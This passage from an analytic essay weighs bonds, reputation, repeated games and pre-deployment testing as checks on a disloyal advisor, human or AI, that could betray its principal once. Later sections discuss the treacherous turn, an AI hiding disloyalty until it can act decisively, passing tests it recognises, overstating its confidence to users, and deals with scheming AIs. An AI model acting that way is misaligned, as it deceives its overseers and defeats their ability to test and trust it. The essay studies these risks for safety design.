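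A 0.9 chance of forfeiture is also optimistic. The treasury would normally report the theft, but the new government runs the treasury and can certify that the transfer was lawful. It can also press the outsider's own government to release the money, or repay the advisor for the lost bond out of the reserves. If f falls to 0.5, deterring a betrayal that is certain to succeed requires a bond of 2 billion, and at 0.1 it requires 10 billion.

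The treasury could raise f by reversing the default, so that the outsider keeps the bond unless several independent parties confirm each year that nothing is wrong. But this would also punish an honest advisor whenever the government fell for unrelated reasons. If that happened on average once in fifty years, a bond of 1.1 billion would cost the advisor an expected 22 million a year, eleven times its salary. The advisor would want an extra 22 million a year in pay before agreeing.

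### What an AI system could forfeit

A program has no savings, so designers of markets for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as advise) have suggested substitutes. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists computing time that the agent deposits in advance, payments that a third party withholds until the work is checked, and a public audit record on which future contracts depend, but it leaves the detailed design for later. An authority could also cancel an agent's registration so that other agents refuse to deal with it, although *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an operator might escape this sanction by copying the agent under a new name.

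Taking computing time from an agent discourages betrayal only if the agent acts to keep computing time, and training may or may not produce that preference. The evidence on milder sanctions is also thin. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents report one another's breaches and restrict the offender's privileges, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. In its scheme, the sanction ultimately reaches the person or company legally responsible for the agent.

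Most practical proposals likewise take the money from people or companies. *The Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements: the human sponsor pays for all damage, the agent must carry insurance, or the agent's account holds a stake in cryptocurrency. Because the insurer bears the loss, insurance can weaken deterrence unless premiums rise quickly with bad conduct. *The Agent Economy* would base premiums partly on past performance, but that record would help an insurer little in pricing a betrayal that can happen only once. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) would deduct part of the stake when an agent acts maliciously, and outside companies may run those agents.

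### When the provider posts the bond

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully developed scheme. A provider (the company that develops and runs the agent) promises that the agent will follow precise rules, such as a ban on sending payments to anyone outside an approved list. The provider locks a deposit into a program on a public blockchain, where the provider cannot rewrite the promise. Software records the agent's actions and gives the user signed fingerprints of the record, so that the user can detect later tampering. A user who suspects a violation posts a small bond and files a claim. An independent verifier checks the record, and the program pays the user if the verifier confirms the violation. A provider that fails to produce the record within three days automatically loses the claim.

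Current liability terms are a weak alternative to a bond. Hua and colleagues cite 2025 business terms in which OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability, with exceptions, to twelve months of fees. If the treasury paid 2 million a year for an AI advisor on such terms, it could usually recover at most 2 million.

In tests on three sets of simulated tasks, the system detected 63.6% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule. Detection ranged from over 90% for attacks with a known goal to under 20% for customer-service work, where the agents' permissions were hard to pick out from the conversation. After the researchers changed some of the software to record permissions explicitly, overall detection rose to 79.8%. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs. If these detection rates carried over to real use, the deposit would have to be 1.57 times the gain at the lower rate and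 1.25 times at the higher one. The true multiples are probably larger, because a user must first notice a violation and the researchers assumed that the agent cannot interfere with the recording.

The scheme mostly doesn't cover advice. A rule can forbid a payment to an unknown account, but no simple check can show that a recommendation to devalue the currency was dishonest. All users also share one deposit. In one of the paper's examples, a reserve of 1 unit of cryptocurrency pays 0.1 per claim, so it covers ten claims, and an eleventh user must wait for more money. Thousands of users may rely on the same model, and a single flaw could give all of them a claim at once.

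The provider can betray the users too. Hua and colleagues point out that a provider that knows how to trigger a violation can do so in its own sessions and pay itself the whole reserve before anyone else files a claim. They note that it could do this only once and would lose its reputation. A provider planning a single large betrayal may accept that loss.

Companies can afford larger bonds than individuals, but a penalty on a company does not always reach the people making the decisions. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model firms for which misconduct is profitable even after fines. They assume that penalties fall short of the gains instead of testing this, but cite evidence that such shortfalls are common, including an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are ever discovered. Limited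 liability and bankruptcy also limit what a company can lose.

Their own results concern how firms respond to fines. In one example, a fine cuts the harm from misconduct from 9 to 7.65 if the manager's contract stays the same. But shareholders then give the manager a slightly larger share of profits to restore the incentive to work, and harm rises to 8.17. Fining managers personally can deter more, but a company can usually cancel the effect by agreeing to pay the fines. A deposit held by a third party solves the bankruptcy problem, since the money is already there, but it does not stop a company from treating the expected loss as a business expense.

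In the treasury's case, a large provider could deposit a bond of 1.1 billion abroad, which no human advisor could do. At Budish's figure for the cost of collateral, this would raise the price of the service by up to 11 million a year. If the chance of forfeiture was 0.9, the company would have no financial reason to direct its system to steal the reserves, and a strong financial reason to test and restrict the system. If the system pursued its own aims anyway, the bond would at most compensate the treasury, and only if someone entitled to claim it was still in office.

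## Weighing future business against one betrayal

Hardly any advisor can post a bond of 1.1 billion, but a treasury can offer any advisor more years of well-paid work. How strongly this deters betrayal depends on V, the value of that future work to the advisor.

### Computing the future value

Let w be the amount by which the advisor's yearly pay exceeds what it could earn elsewhere, and let r be its discount rate, the percentage by which it marks down income for each year of waiting. If the pay arrives at the end of every year and never stops, then

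V = w ÷ (1 + r) + w ÷ (1 + r)² + … = w ÷ r.

If the work stops after T years, the sum is smaller:

V = (w ÷ r) × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ].

The treasury advisor's 40 million comes from the first formula, with w at 2 million and r at 5%. That figure assumes a patient advisor, a permanent post and a name that the advisor cannot replace. Changing one assumption at a time gives these values:

| Situation | V (millions) |
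|---|---|
| Permanent post, 5% discount rate | 40 |
| Impatient advisor, 20% discount rate | 10 |
| 10% chance each year that the post disappears for unrelated reasons | 12 |
| Post ends after ten years | 15.4 |
| Post ends after three years | 5.4 |
| Advisor can return under a new name after three years without work | 5.4 |

The last two figures match because an advisor that can start over after three years loses only three years of fees, no matter how long it might have stayed. The same is true of a dismissed consultant who moves abroad and of software that reappears under another name.

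A known end date does more harm than the table suggests. In the last year the advisor has only one payment left to lose, and after receiving it has none. A client who foresees this will not ask for advice in the final round, so the round before it becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies again. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, a University of Copenhagen working paper, shows that in a model of repeated advice this reasoning extends back to the first round, so the client never consults the advisor. This is one drawback of shorter terms, and an open-ended relationship avoids it.

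The treasury could raise the fee, but to deter an ordinary theft of 1 billion, with the courts still working, it would need a V of about 1,100 million on top of the 10 million bond. At a 5% discount rate, it would have to pay the advisor 55 million a year above its outside earnings, more than 27 times the present fee. As with Budish's miners, the yearly payment has to rise with the largest amount that anyone could take.

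### When a good reputation adds to the temptation

Advisors usually earn more because clients give them more to do, which also lets them steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this for AI agents that sell services in online markets. Customers choose agents by their public ratings and by how much of a track record supports them. Whoever controls an agent can abandon its identity after a fraud and come back with a new one.

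In each period the agent either serves its customers honestly for a fee or takes a share of the money passing through its hands and starts again. The market may also require a deposit in proportion to the agent's business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Betrayal brings in more than honesty in the current period if

(θ − f − (1 − a)D) × v > K

- v is the volume of business that customers send to the agent, which grows with its reputation.
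- θ is the share of that business the agent could take.
- f is the honest fee, as a share of the business.
- D is the forfeitable deposit, also as a share of the business.
- a is the cost per period of tying up one unit of deposit.
- K is the fixed cost of starting again.

The condition compares a cheat's payoff, (θ − D)v − K, with an honest agent's, fv − aDv. It omits the cost of doing the work well, and that cost makes cheating slightly more attractive.

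Setting v at its maximum gives the deposit at which this one-period gain disappears even for the busiest agent:

D = (θ − f − K ÷ v) ÷ (1 − a).

In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, the largest possible volume is 1, and an agent can take 70% of its business, earns a 6% fee and pays 0.05 to start again. If tying up the deposit costs 3%, the threshold is 0.61, so a market that relied on deposits alone would have to hold 61% of everything the agent handles.

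A smaller deposit can keep an agent honest if it cares about the future, because cheating would also lose it later fees. Let β be the value today of one unit of income next period. If reputations hardly change from one period to the next, honest service forever is worth fv ÷ (1 − β) without a deposit, while cheating yields θv at once. Both amounts are proportional to v, so more business makes the agent more trustworthy if f ÷ (1 − β) is greater than θ, and less trustworthy if it is smaller.

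With the baseline figures, a fairly patient agent (β = 0.95) values the stream of fees at 1.2 per unit of business and can steal only 0.7, so a better reputation keeps it honest. At β = 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6. An agent with less than about 45% of the maximum business stays honest because it would lose too much by starting again, but a busier one gains by cheating, so the agents that customers trust most would rob them. A deposit of about 8% of an agent's business is enough to keep even the busiest honest, assuming that an agent that starts again never regains its standing. An agent that could recover quickly would have less to lose, and the market would need to hold a larger deposit.

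Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. Larger deposits and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was the best choice. That range was also generally smaller when a cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it kept its old one with a worse rating, because keeping the old identity also preserved its long record. The simple formula was almost exact when each period changed a reputation by 0.1%. It became less accurate as that figure rose toward 20%, and more reputation then increased the temptation to cheat in some positions and reduced it in others. Deposits also led honest agents to put less effort into winning extra business, because tying up money made that business less profitable.

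The treasury is far inside the dangerous region. Its advisor earns 2 million a year, or 0.2% of the 1 billion it handles. The present value of the advisor's fees, including this year's, is about 4% of what it could take. If the treasury doubled both the annual fee and the reserves under the advisor's control, V would double, but so would the gap between V and G.

Even a very patient advisor may sometimes cheat. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studies a seller who would gain by cheating at every sale. Buyers keep coming as long as honest service is likely enough. For example, a buyer who gains 1 from good service and loses 3 from bad will buy if the chance of good service is at least 75%. In the outcomes that are best for the seller, it builds a reputation, uses some of it up by cheating, then rebuilds it. Clients can tolerate this when each loss is small, but an advisor whose betrayal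 is decisive has no need to rebuild its reputation afterward.

### How far people hold back

People give up immediate gains to protect their influence, at least when the gains are small. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment with 690 participants in groups of five investors and one advisor. In every round, each investor either kept 7 units of play money or invested them. Each person who invested received the number of people who invested plus a quality score between 0 and 5, which the investors could not see. The advisor received an estimate of the score, correct 80% of the time in most versions, and then recommended whether to invest.

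The advisor's interests differed from the investors' at low scores. If the score was 1 and everybody invested, each investor received 6 instead of 7, but the advisor received 10 instead of 2. Groups played ten rounds without advice and twenty with it. The advisor then played another twenty rounds with a new group, which could see the advisor's record.

In the first twenty rounds of advice, only 12 of the 84 advisors in the main versions of the experiment consistently recommended investing whenever it suited themselves. Another 44 consistently held back more than that, and 28 followed no clear rule. In groups that had invested little before the advice began, advisors who gave up only the most selfish recommendations were more than twice as likely as the others to earn above the median. Cooper and colleagues estimate that one piece of bad advice lost the advisor about 0.7 of its five followers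 on each of the next two occasions when it recommended investing, after which the effect faded. The damage also carried over to new groups, where advisors with no bad advice on their record persuaded an average of 4.1 investors and those with two or more instances persuaded 2.9.

In another version, a computer always sent the recommendation that suited the advisor. The advisor earned no more than human advisors did, and investors followed the advice 67% of the time instead of 80%.

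Everyone knew when the session would end, yet restraint did not unravel as it does in Schottmüller's model. This is because even in the last round, investors can expect 7.73 units from following a self-serving advisor, compared with 7 from ignoring one. They can therefore reward a restrained advisor by listening at the end and punish a greedy one by ignoring the advice. The theory still predicts that restraint cannot last through the final two rounds.

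The most an advisor in the experiment could gain from one dishonest recommendation was 32 cents (at 25 units to the dollar), and there were usually many later rounds in which the advisor could lose it again. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh the value of future business (V) against the gain from betrayal (G) when the two are of similar size, but it has little bearing on an advisor who could take five hundred years' pay at once.

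Schottmüller mainly argues that a good reputation can weaken the restraint. In his model, a client repeatedly picks from several options, knowing that one of them pays the adviser a bonus but not which one. The client judges the adviser's competence from results. An adviser whose competence is in doubt has to give good advice, because one failure may get it dismissed. When the client is nearly certain that the adviser is competent, a failure looks like bad luck, so the adviser can safely recommend the option with the bonus.

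Schottmüller works through a case with three options, in which a competent adviser's first choice is right 90% of the time:

- If the client thinks the chance that the adviser is competent is below 35%, the client dismisses it.
- Between 35% and 75%, the adviser always gives its best advice.
- Above 75%, the adviser takes the bonus whenever it comes with the second-best option and often when it comes with the worst.

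When the client is almost sure of the adviser's competence, the recommendations are right only about 34% of the time, barely better than picking at random. In response, the client sometimes dismisses an adviser it believes to be excellent, and the relationship lasts fewer than seven rounds on average. Both sides would do better if the adviser could commit to honesty, but the client has no way to check. Schottmüller's real-life example is Jack Grubman, a leading financial analyst. According to a private email later made public, Grubman recommended AT&T shares as part of a plan to get his children into a prestigious preschool.

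In the deterrence condition, this kind of reputation leaves V high but lowers q. In the example, an advisor of doubtful competence loses its job after one failure. A client convinced of the advisor's competence only sometimes dismisses it after a failure, suspecting that it may have been pursuing the bonus. Competence does not always have this effect. When Cooper and colleagues raised the accuracy of the advisor's information from 80% to 90%, advisors and investors both earned more. The investors knew how accurate the information was and still followed the advice less after bad results. To keep a brilliant advisor honest, a principal therefore needs to penalise bad results consistently, even without doubting the advisor's ability.

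### Language models in repeated games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran similar tests on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, counting one model twice because they tested it with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, two cooperators got 2 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner got nothing. Every model was instructed to maximise its own points.

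When they played only once, all the recent models defected nearly every time. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation pay, and scored the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 |
| Reputation: new partners each round, who see the player's recent record | 0.32 |
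| Reputation, with the partners' own histories added | 0.23 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that enforce payments between players | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others. Cooperation rose to nearly 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts, where cooperative models scored higher, but fell to 0.02 in the single game.

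It is less clear that the models cooperated because of the value of future rounds. Under repetition, they cooperated about equally whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. That could be sensible, because if a partner never forgives a defection, the prisoner's dilemma above rewards cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%. Under the reputation arrangements, however, the models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if V were driving their cooperation.

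These results tell us little about high stakes, because a larger prize for betrayal makes cooperation harder to sustain. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperation remains the better choice only until the lone defector's prize reaches 6 points. At 100 points, the chance of another round would have to be about 99%. Tewolde and colleagues did not test prizes that large, and even those would only be points. No player in their games could win so completely that the next round never took place, or refuse to hand over the points a contract required. The results do suggest that a principal should not count on a model's goodwill when it is instructed to be selfish and betrayal has no consequences.

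### Giving AI systems something to lose

Most AI systems today have no V of their own, because the law does not let them own what they earn and their operators can retrain or delete them at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future systems that match human abilities and pursue goals people do not share. They argue that existing law would put such systems and humanity in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to disable the other permanently, whatever it expected the other to do, although both would be better off at peace.

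As a remedy, *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies already have, so that they could make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. People and AI systems could then trade repeatedly in small amounts. Neither side would risk much in any one exchange, and each would lose a growing stream of income by attacking. An enforceable right to property also makes that income credible, unlike a ruler's bare promise of a future reward.

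The strongest reply is that future income stops mattering once an attack is sure to succeed. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a young AI that promises to share its winnings if people let it grow into a superintelligence. The researchers expect it to break the promise, since it probably would not value honour for its own sake and nobody could punish it afterwards. Even if the AI could bind itself, that would not help, because people could not tell a real commitment from a false one. In principle, two programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. The institute has built programs that cooperate only with partners they can prove will do the same, but people cannot read an AI system in that way.

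The deterrence condition for decisive betrayals shows where each side is right. Suppose that an AI advisor has no bond, could gain 1,000 million by seizing control, and faces a 0.9 chance of punishment if it fails. Trade that it would lose after a failed attempt deters it up to the following chances of success:

| Yearly gain from trade (millions) | V at 5% (millions) | Highest chance of success deterred |
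|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 400 | 26% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 97% |

Salib and Goldstein's proposal raises V, which can make a large difference for a system that might well lose a fight. It doesn't reduce what the system could seize (G) or its chance of seizing it (s), and wealth earned through trade might increase that chance. As s approaches certainty, no amount of trade is enough to deter betrayal. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) takes a more sympathetic view but reaches the same limit. It urges people to show AI systems early on that they are willing to cooperate, because people will be unable to enforce any arrangement once the systems surpass them.

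G does shrink if winning would destroy something the winner still wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is selfish and stronger than humanity but still profits from what people produce. If people can move to a rival AI, taking too much drives them away and reduces the first AI's later income. If they cannot leave, they can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI does best to take only part of their output. This is more an argument against extermination than against betrayal, and it holds only while human work is worth more to the AI than the resources people use.

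Other AI systems might also punish the betrayer. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their own software and computing resources, argues that they would keep to such a bargain partly for protection against each other. If there were a 50% chance that some system able and willing to punish survived a successful betrayal, the stake required at s = 99% would fall from 110,000 million to about 2,200 million. But unlike the Stanleys at Bosworth, the other systems would have to prefer the old order to a share of the proceeds.

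Bargains look most promising with systems too weak to take over. The critics at If Anyone Builds It accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such systems, even if they are already working against their developers, to help prevent takeovers by more dangerous ones built later. The more an AI doubts it will be paid, the more people must promise. If it sees only a one-in-four chance, they must promise four times as much. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, without long-term promises. A treasury could apply the same rule to any advisor by paying for each piece of work as it arrives and keeping promised rewards small.

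## Judging what a clean record shows

A treasury that cannot pay enough to make every betrayal unprofitable may instead rely on experience and give the most authority to an advisor with a clean record, meaning one with no observed betrayals. Whether that record is good evidence of loyalty depends on what a disloyal advisor would have done in the same cases.

### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a principal who repeatedly decides whether to trust an advisor without knowing if the advisor is a friend, who wants the same outcomes as the principal, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Some decisions matter more than others. After each one, the principal learns whether the advice was true, so a single lie exposes an enemy.

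The enemy can exploit the principal's trust only once. Suppose it could gain 1 by lying about any of nine routine decisions and 100 by lying about the tenth. If it lies at the start, it gains 1 and the principal never listens to it again. If it tells the truth nine times, it can gain 100. The principal therefore receives accurate advice until the tenth decision, but the enemy gives it to preserve the chance of betrayal, whereas an ordinary advisor stays honest to keep earning fees.

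German counter-intelligence seems to have reasoned this way in the Second World War, after it gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. It kept the network's radios transmitting to Moscow and, at least at first, sent accurate and important information. It presumably wanted Moscow to believe a false message at a critical moment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the AI version its usual name, the treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system with goals that conflict with human goals cooperates while it is weak, because people could still stop it, and turns on them once they can't. An advisor planning a decisive betrayal has reason to wait for both the large gain (G) that Sobel's enemy waits for and the high chance of success (s) that Bostrom's AI waits for.

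A principal can anticipate some of this. If every enemy waited for the tenth decision to lie, the principal would ignore the advice on that decision and trust it on the other nine, so enemies would do better to lie earlier. Some enemies therefore lie early, and the principal learns something from a clean record. In *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) note that in Sobel's model an enemy with a better reputation is less likely to lie. But the principal's wariness helps only while the principal still makes the decision. An advisor who can move the reserves without a second signature can do so even if the principal distrusts it that day.

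### What fifty clean cases show

Suppose that 5% of the people who apply to advise the treasury are disloyal. Let d be that prior chance, and let c be the chance that a disloyal advisor would have produced the record the treasury has seen. If loyal advisors always have clean records, Bayes' rule gives

chance of disloyalty after a clean record = dc ÷ (dc + 1 − d).

If disloyal advisors lie in 10% of routine cases, and the treasury notices every lie, the chance that one of them handles 50 cases without lying is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After 50 cases without a lie, the chance that the treasury's advisor is disloyal falls from 5% to about 0.03%. If disloyal advisors all wait for the decisive case, c is 1 and the chance stays at 5%, whether the advisor has handled 50 cases or 5,000.

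The truth is probably somewhere in between, with some disloyal advisors who cannot resist small lies and others who can:

| Share of disloyal advisors who wait | Chance of disloyalty after 50 clean cases | After 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| One in ten | 0.55% | 0.52% |
| Half | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If one in ten disloyal advisors waits for a single catastrophic betrayal, the treasury learns a good deal from the first 50 cases and almost nothing from the next 450. After those 50, about 96% of the remaining disloyal advisors are the ones who wait, because the treasury has already removed most of the petty cheats, who were never likely to bring down the government.

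Loyal advisors also make mistakes that look like lies. Suppose they do so in 2% of routine cases, while disloyal advisors are all patient and check their work so carefully that they never do. Then 50 spotless cases raise the chance that an advisor is disloyal from 5% to about 13%. The assumption about disloyal advisors is strong, and nobody should dismiss an advisor for being careful, but a perfect record is not always better evidence of loyalty than a slightly imperfect one.

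Records are more useful against everyday misreporting, which AI systems do engage in. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. They told the model its true chance of success, and it then reported its confidence to the user. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The researchers estimate that this misreporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss remains even if the user knows the agent exaggerates, because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs to choose well.

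They also prove that fully honest reporting cannot last in their two-period model, because users who believed every report would excuse the failures, as Schottmüller's trusting clients do. Such exaggerations produce failures that a user can count, so a long record should expose them. But the record still has gaps, because the user sees a result only after delegating, and an agent can avoid a failure by reporting low confidence and leaving the work to the user. None of this is evidence that the model would take part in a catastrophic betrayal.

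Aperjis and colleagues question whether a clean record is reassuring even in a model where all advisors have the same character and only the temptation to betray varies from one dealing to the next. Clients see how many times an advisor has betrayed and stop trusting it once the count reaches a fixed number. An advisor with more betrayals on its record is less likely to betray again, because it has fewer left before it loses their trust.

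Suppose, as an invented example, that each honest dealing is worth 1 to an advisor and each betrayal brings an extra gain that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. The advisor has a 90% chance of surviving to the next dealing, and clients abandon it after two betrayals. Its best strategy is to betray in about 44% of dealings while its record is clean and in about 26% after one betrayal. A principal who tolerates one lapse in effect lets every advisor with a clean record betray once without being abandoned, and one betrayal is enough if it is decisive.

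A count of complaints also leaves out what was at stake. Aperjis and colleagues note that eBay's summary score shows how many bad ratings a seller has received but not the prices of the items, so a seller could be honest about cheap items and lie about a very expensive one. The treasury should at least list, beside each clean case, what its advisor could have gained by cheating. If the largest such gain is 2 million, the treasury has no direct evidence of how the advisor would behave with 1 billion at stake.

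### An experiment with one decision that mattered most

Between 2007 and 2019, economists at the Laboratoire d'Economie Experimentale de Paris tested 417 participants, mostly undergraduates, to see whether people use Sobel's strategy and whether others anticipate it. A sender and a receiver played together for 20 periods. In each period, the sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver, who saw only the message, chose a number and earned more the closer it was to the hidden one. Human senders earned more the further apart the two numbers were. After every period, the receiver found out whether the message had been true.

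Period 5 counted five times as much as any other. In the baseline version, two of every ten senders were computers that always told the truth, and receivers knew this. They also knew that human senders lied in half of the 20 periods on average, because the software gave each human sender a stock of 9, 10 or 11 lies. But nobody told receivers what the human senders stood to gain. Each group played the 20-period game five times, with new pairs each time.

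In the baseline, 28% of human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth. Standard theory, which assumes that all players reason correctly about one another, predicts 14%. It also predicts that this tactic earns no more than lying earlier, because otherwise more senders would use it until receivers stopped believing them. But senders who first lied in period 5 earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who first lied in periods 1 to 4.

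The tactic worked because receivers trusted the wrong people. Among receivers who had seen no lie in the first four periods, 57% grew steadily more trusting through period 5. Another 24% grew more trusting until period 4, then became more cautious when the stakes rose. The cautious group had higher expected gains over the five periods, 695 points against 615. The remaining receivers fitted neither pattern.

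The trusting receivers' mistake resembles the one in the treasury example. If human senders lied at random half the time, only one in sixteen would tell the truth four times running. A receiver who assumes this puts the chance of facing a human at 20% after four true messages, and the chance of a lie in period 5 at 10%. But 28% of human senders waited until period 5 to lie, so the true chance of a lie was a little over half and the message was nearly useless. The average receiver acted as if the chance of a lie was about 29%. The economists found that Ettinger and Jehiel's 2010 theory of deception fits the baseline results well if three-quarters of players reason in this rough way and a quarter reason strategically.

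They also ran four variants:

| Version | Predicted share who wait, then lie | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 28% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 25% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what senders gain | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 14% | 5% |

Doubling the weight of period 5 should have made waiting more common, but it became less common. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that people wait more often as the prize grows, at least between weights of five and ten. Possibly more receivers noticed the danger, and senders expected this.

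The last variant is closest to a decisive betrayal, since nothing follows the important decision, yet hardly anyone used the tactic. The senders seem to have told the truth or lied more or less at random in every period, which would by itself produce the pattern about 3% of the time, so the tactic's rarity is not good evidence of scruples. Neither the standard theory nor the alternative explains why they behaved this way. The experiment shows that some people will build trust to abuse it and that many others are deceived, but it does not give a rate that a treasury could apply to its own advisors.

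Receivers learned from being deceived. In the last two games of the baseline, 30% of those who had already met a sender who waited and then lied became cautious in period 5, against 3% of those who had not. When receivers also knew what senders gained, the figures were 60% and 17%, and in the last three games of that version senders who waited no longer earned significantly more than those who lied early. A treasury cannot learn this way from a decisive betrayal of its own, so it has to learn from what happened to others, but in the baseline almost nobody became cautious without personal experience.

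### Starting small

People often advise giving a new advisor small decisions and raising the stakes as it proves itself. The treasury might let its advisor control 1 million in the first year, 10 million in the second, 100 million in the third and 1 billion in the fourth. If the advisor makes mistakes or steals small sums, the treasury finds out before it has lost much.

A patient thief can easily build a clean record. Suppose an advisor can steal everything it controls, but only once, and it controls 1 million this year and 10 million next year. At a 5% discount rate, next year's 10 million is worth about 9.5 million today, so the advisor leaves the first million alone. The same reasoning applies before each later tenfold increase. The advisor would steal at the start only if it valued next year's money at less than a tenth of this year's.

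The patient thief will be tempted to steal early only if the treasury raises the stakes more slowly than the thief's discount rate. At 4% a year, raising them from 1 million to 1 billion takes about 176 years. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the post disappears, the thief is less willing to wait, so the stakes can rise by 16% a year, but reaching 1 billion still takes about 47 years.

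*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that rising stakes can nevertheless be the best arrangement, although for a different purpose. In its model, the possible traitor is the person who receives the advice. An investor, for instance, may hide aims that the financial advisor does not share, and the advisor will stop giving useful information once these come out. Either of them can set the stakes in each period.

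If the possible conflict is large and the receiver's initial reputation is poor, the stakes start small and grow. A larger possible conflict makes them start smaller and rise faster. A biased receiver sometimes takes the decision it prefers, which reveals its bias, and sometimes takes the unbiased decision against its own interests so that it keeps getting information. Each unbiased decision improves its reputation, and the stakes rise just fast enough to keep a biased receiver indifferent between the two choices. In the last period the stakes are highest and reputation has no further use, so a biased receiver that has not yet revealed itself takes the decision it prefers.

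In this arrangement, Atakan and colleagues' advisor would rather keep talking to a biased receiver than expose it at the start, because both gain from accurate information in the meantime. A treasury at risk of a decisive betrayal would instead give up years of good advice to learn early whether its advisor is disloyal, but rising stakes give a disloyal advisor a reason to hide until the end.

### Tests the advisor cannot recognise

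An advisor can wait for the decisive case only if it knows which case that is. If the treasury could stage convincing opportunities to steal, any opportunity the advisor tried to take would probably be a test. If there were 20 staged opportunities for every real one, and theft succeeded in 90% of the real ones, an attempt would have a 4.29% chance of success (0.9 ÷ 21). That is just under 4.31%, the point at which the advisor's stake of 50 million stops deterring theft.

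*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that such tests can work even when the advisor has nothing to lose. In the paper's model, a principal can test a possibly disloyal AI system before deployment, but cannot punish it or restrict what it does afterwards. If a disloyal system can recognise the tests, they are useless, because it will behave well in all of them and betray the principal once deployed.

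But a principal can do something to software that it cannot do to a person, which is to run many copies or reset the system's memory after each test. The system then has no idea whether it is in its first test, its fiftieth or the real task. Suppose the principal deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. A disloyal system gains R if it betrays the principal in the real task, loses 1 if it has to behave well there, and gets nothing if the principal never deploys it. Because it cannot tell the occasions apart, it must behave well with the same probability p in all of them. Its expected payoff is

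pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p],

which is greatest when

p = [N ÷ (N + 1)] × [R ÷ (R + 1)].

It cannot set p to 1, because then it would never get to betray anyone. So it takes a small risk every time, and over many tests those risks add up. With 50 tests and a 5% prior chance of disloyalty, the formula gives these results for a modest prize and a very large one:

| | R = 9 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal system behaves well each time | 88% | 98% |
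| Disloyal system passes all 50 tests | 0.2% | 35% |
| Chance of disloyalty after a clean record | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Chance that the deployed system then betrays | 0.001% | 0.04% |

The larger prize makes the system more careful, so it is much more likely to pass. But it is equally careful in the real task, because it cannot tell that the task is real, and it betrays the principal there only about 2% of the time. If it could recognise the real task, the chance of betrayal would still be 5%. This is the best reason to think that a clean record can be informative about a decisive betrayal.

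The tests do not have to imitate the real task perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, a principal can catch almost every disloyal system even if the system picks up hints about whether it is being tested, provided that no hint appears only in the real task. If one does, a disloyal system can behave loyally until it detects that hint.

Human advisors remember their tests, so the principal would have to draw the number of tests at random to keep them from knowing when the tests are over. This works in theory if the principal commits in advance to follow the draw. But the draw will sometimes require handing over full authority after no tests, and a sensible principal would refuse. Chen and colleagues show that without such a commitment, tests are useless against an advisor with a full memory, because it knows when it has passed the last possible test and can betray the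 principal then.

They also say the method applies only to tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly, whose results the principal can judge, and that have real consequences only outside the test. A treasury can fake an invoice or an unguarded account, but it would struggle to fake a government near collapse, along with the accomplices, news coverage and market prices that an advisor could check.

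### AI systems that suspect a test

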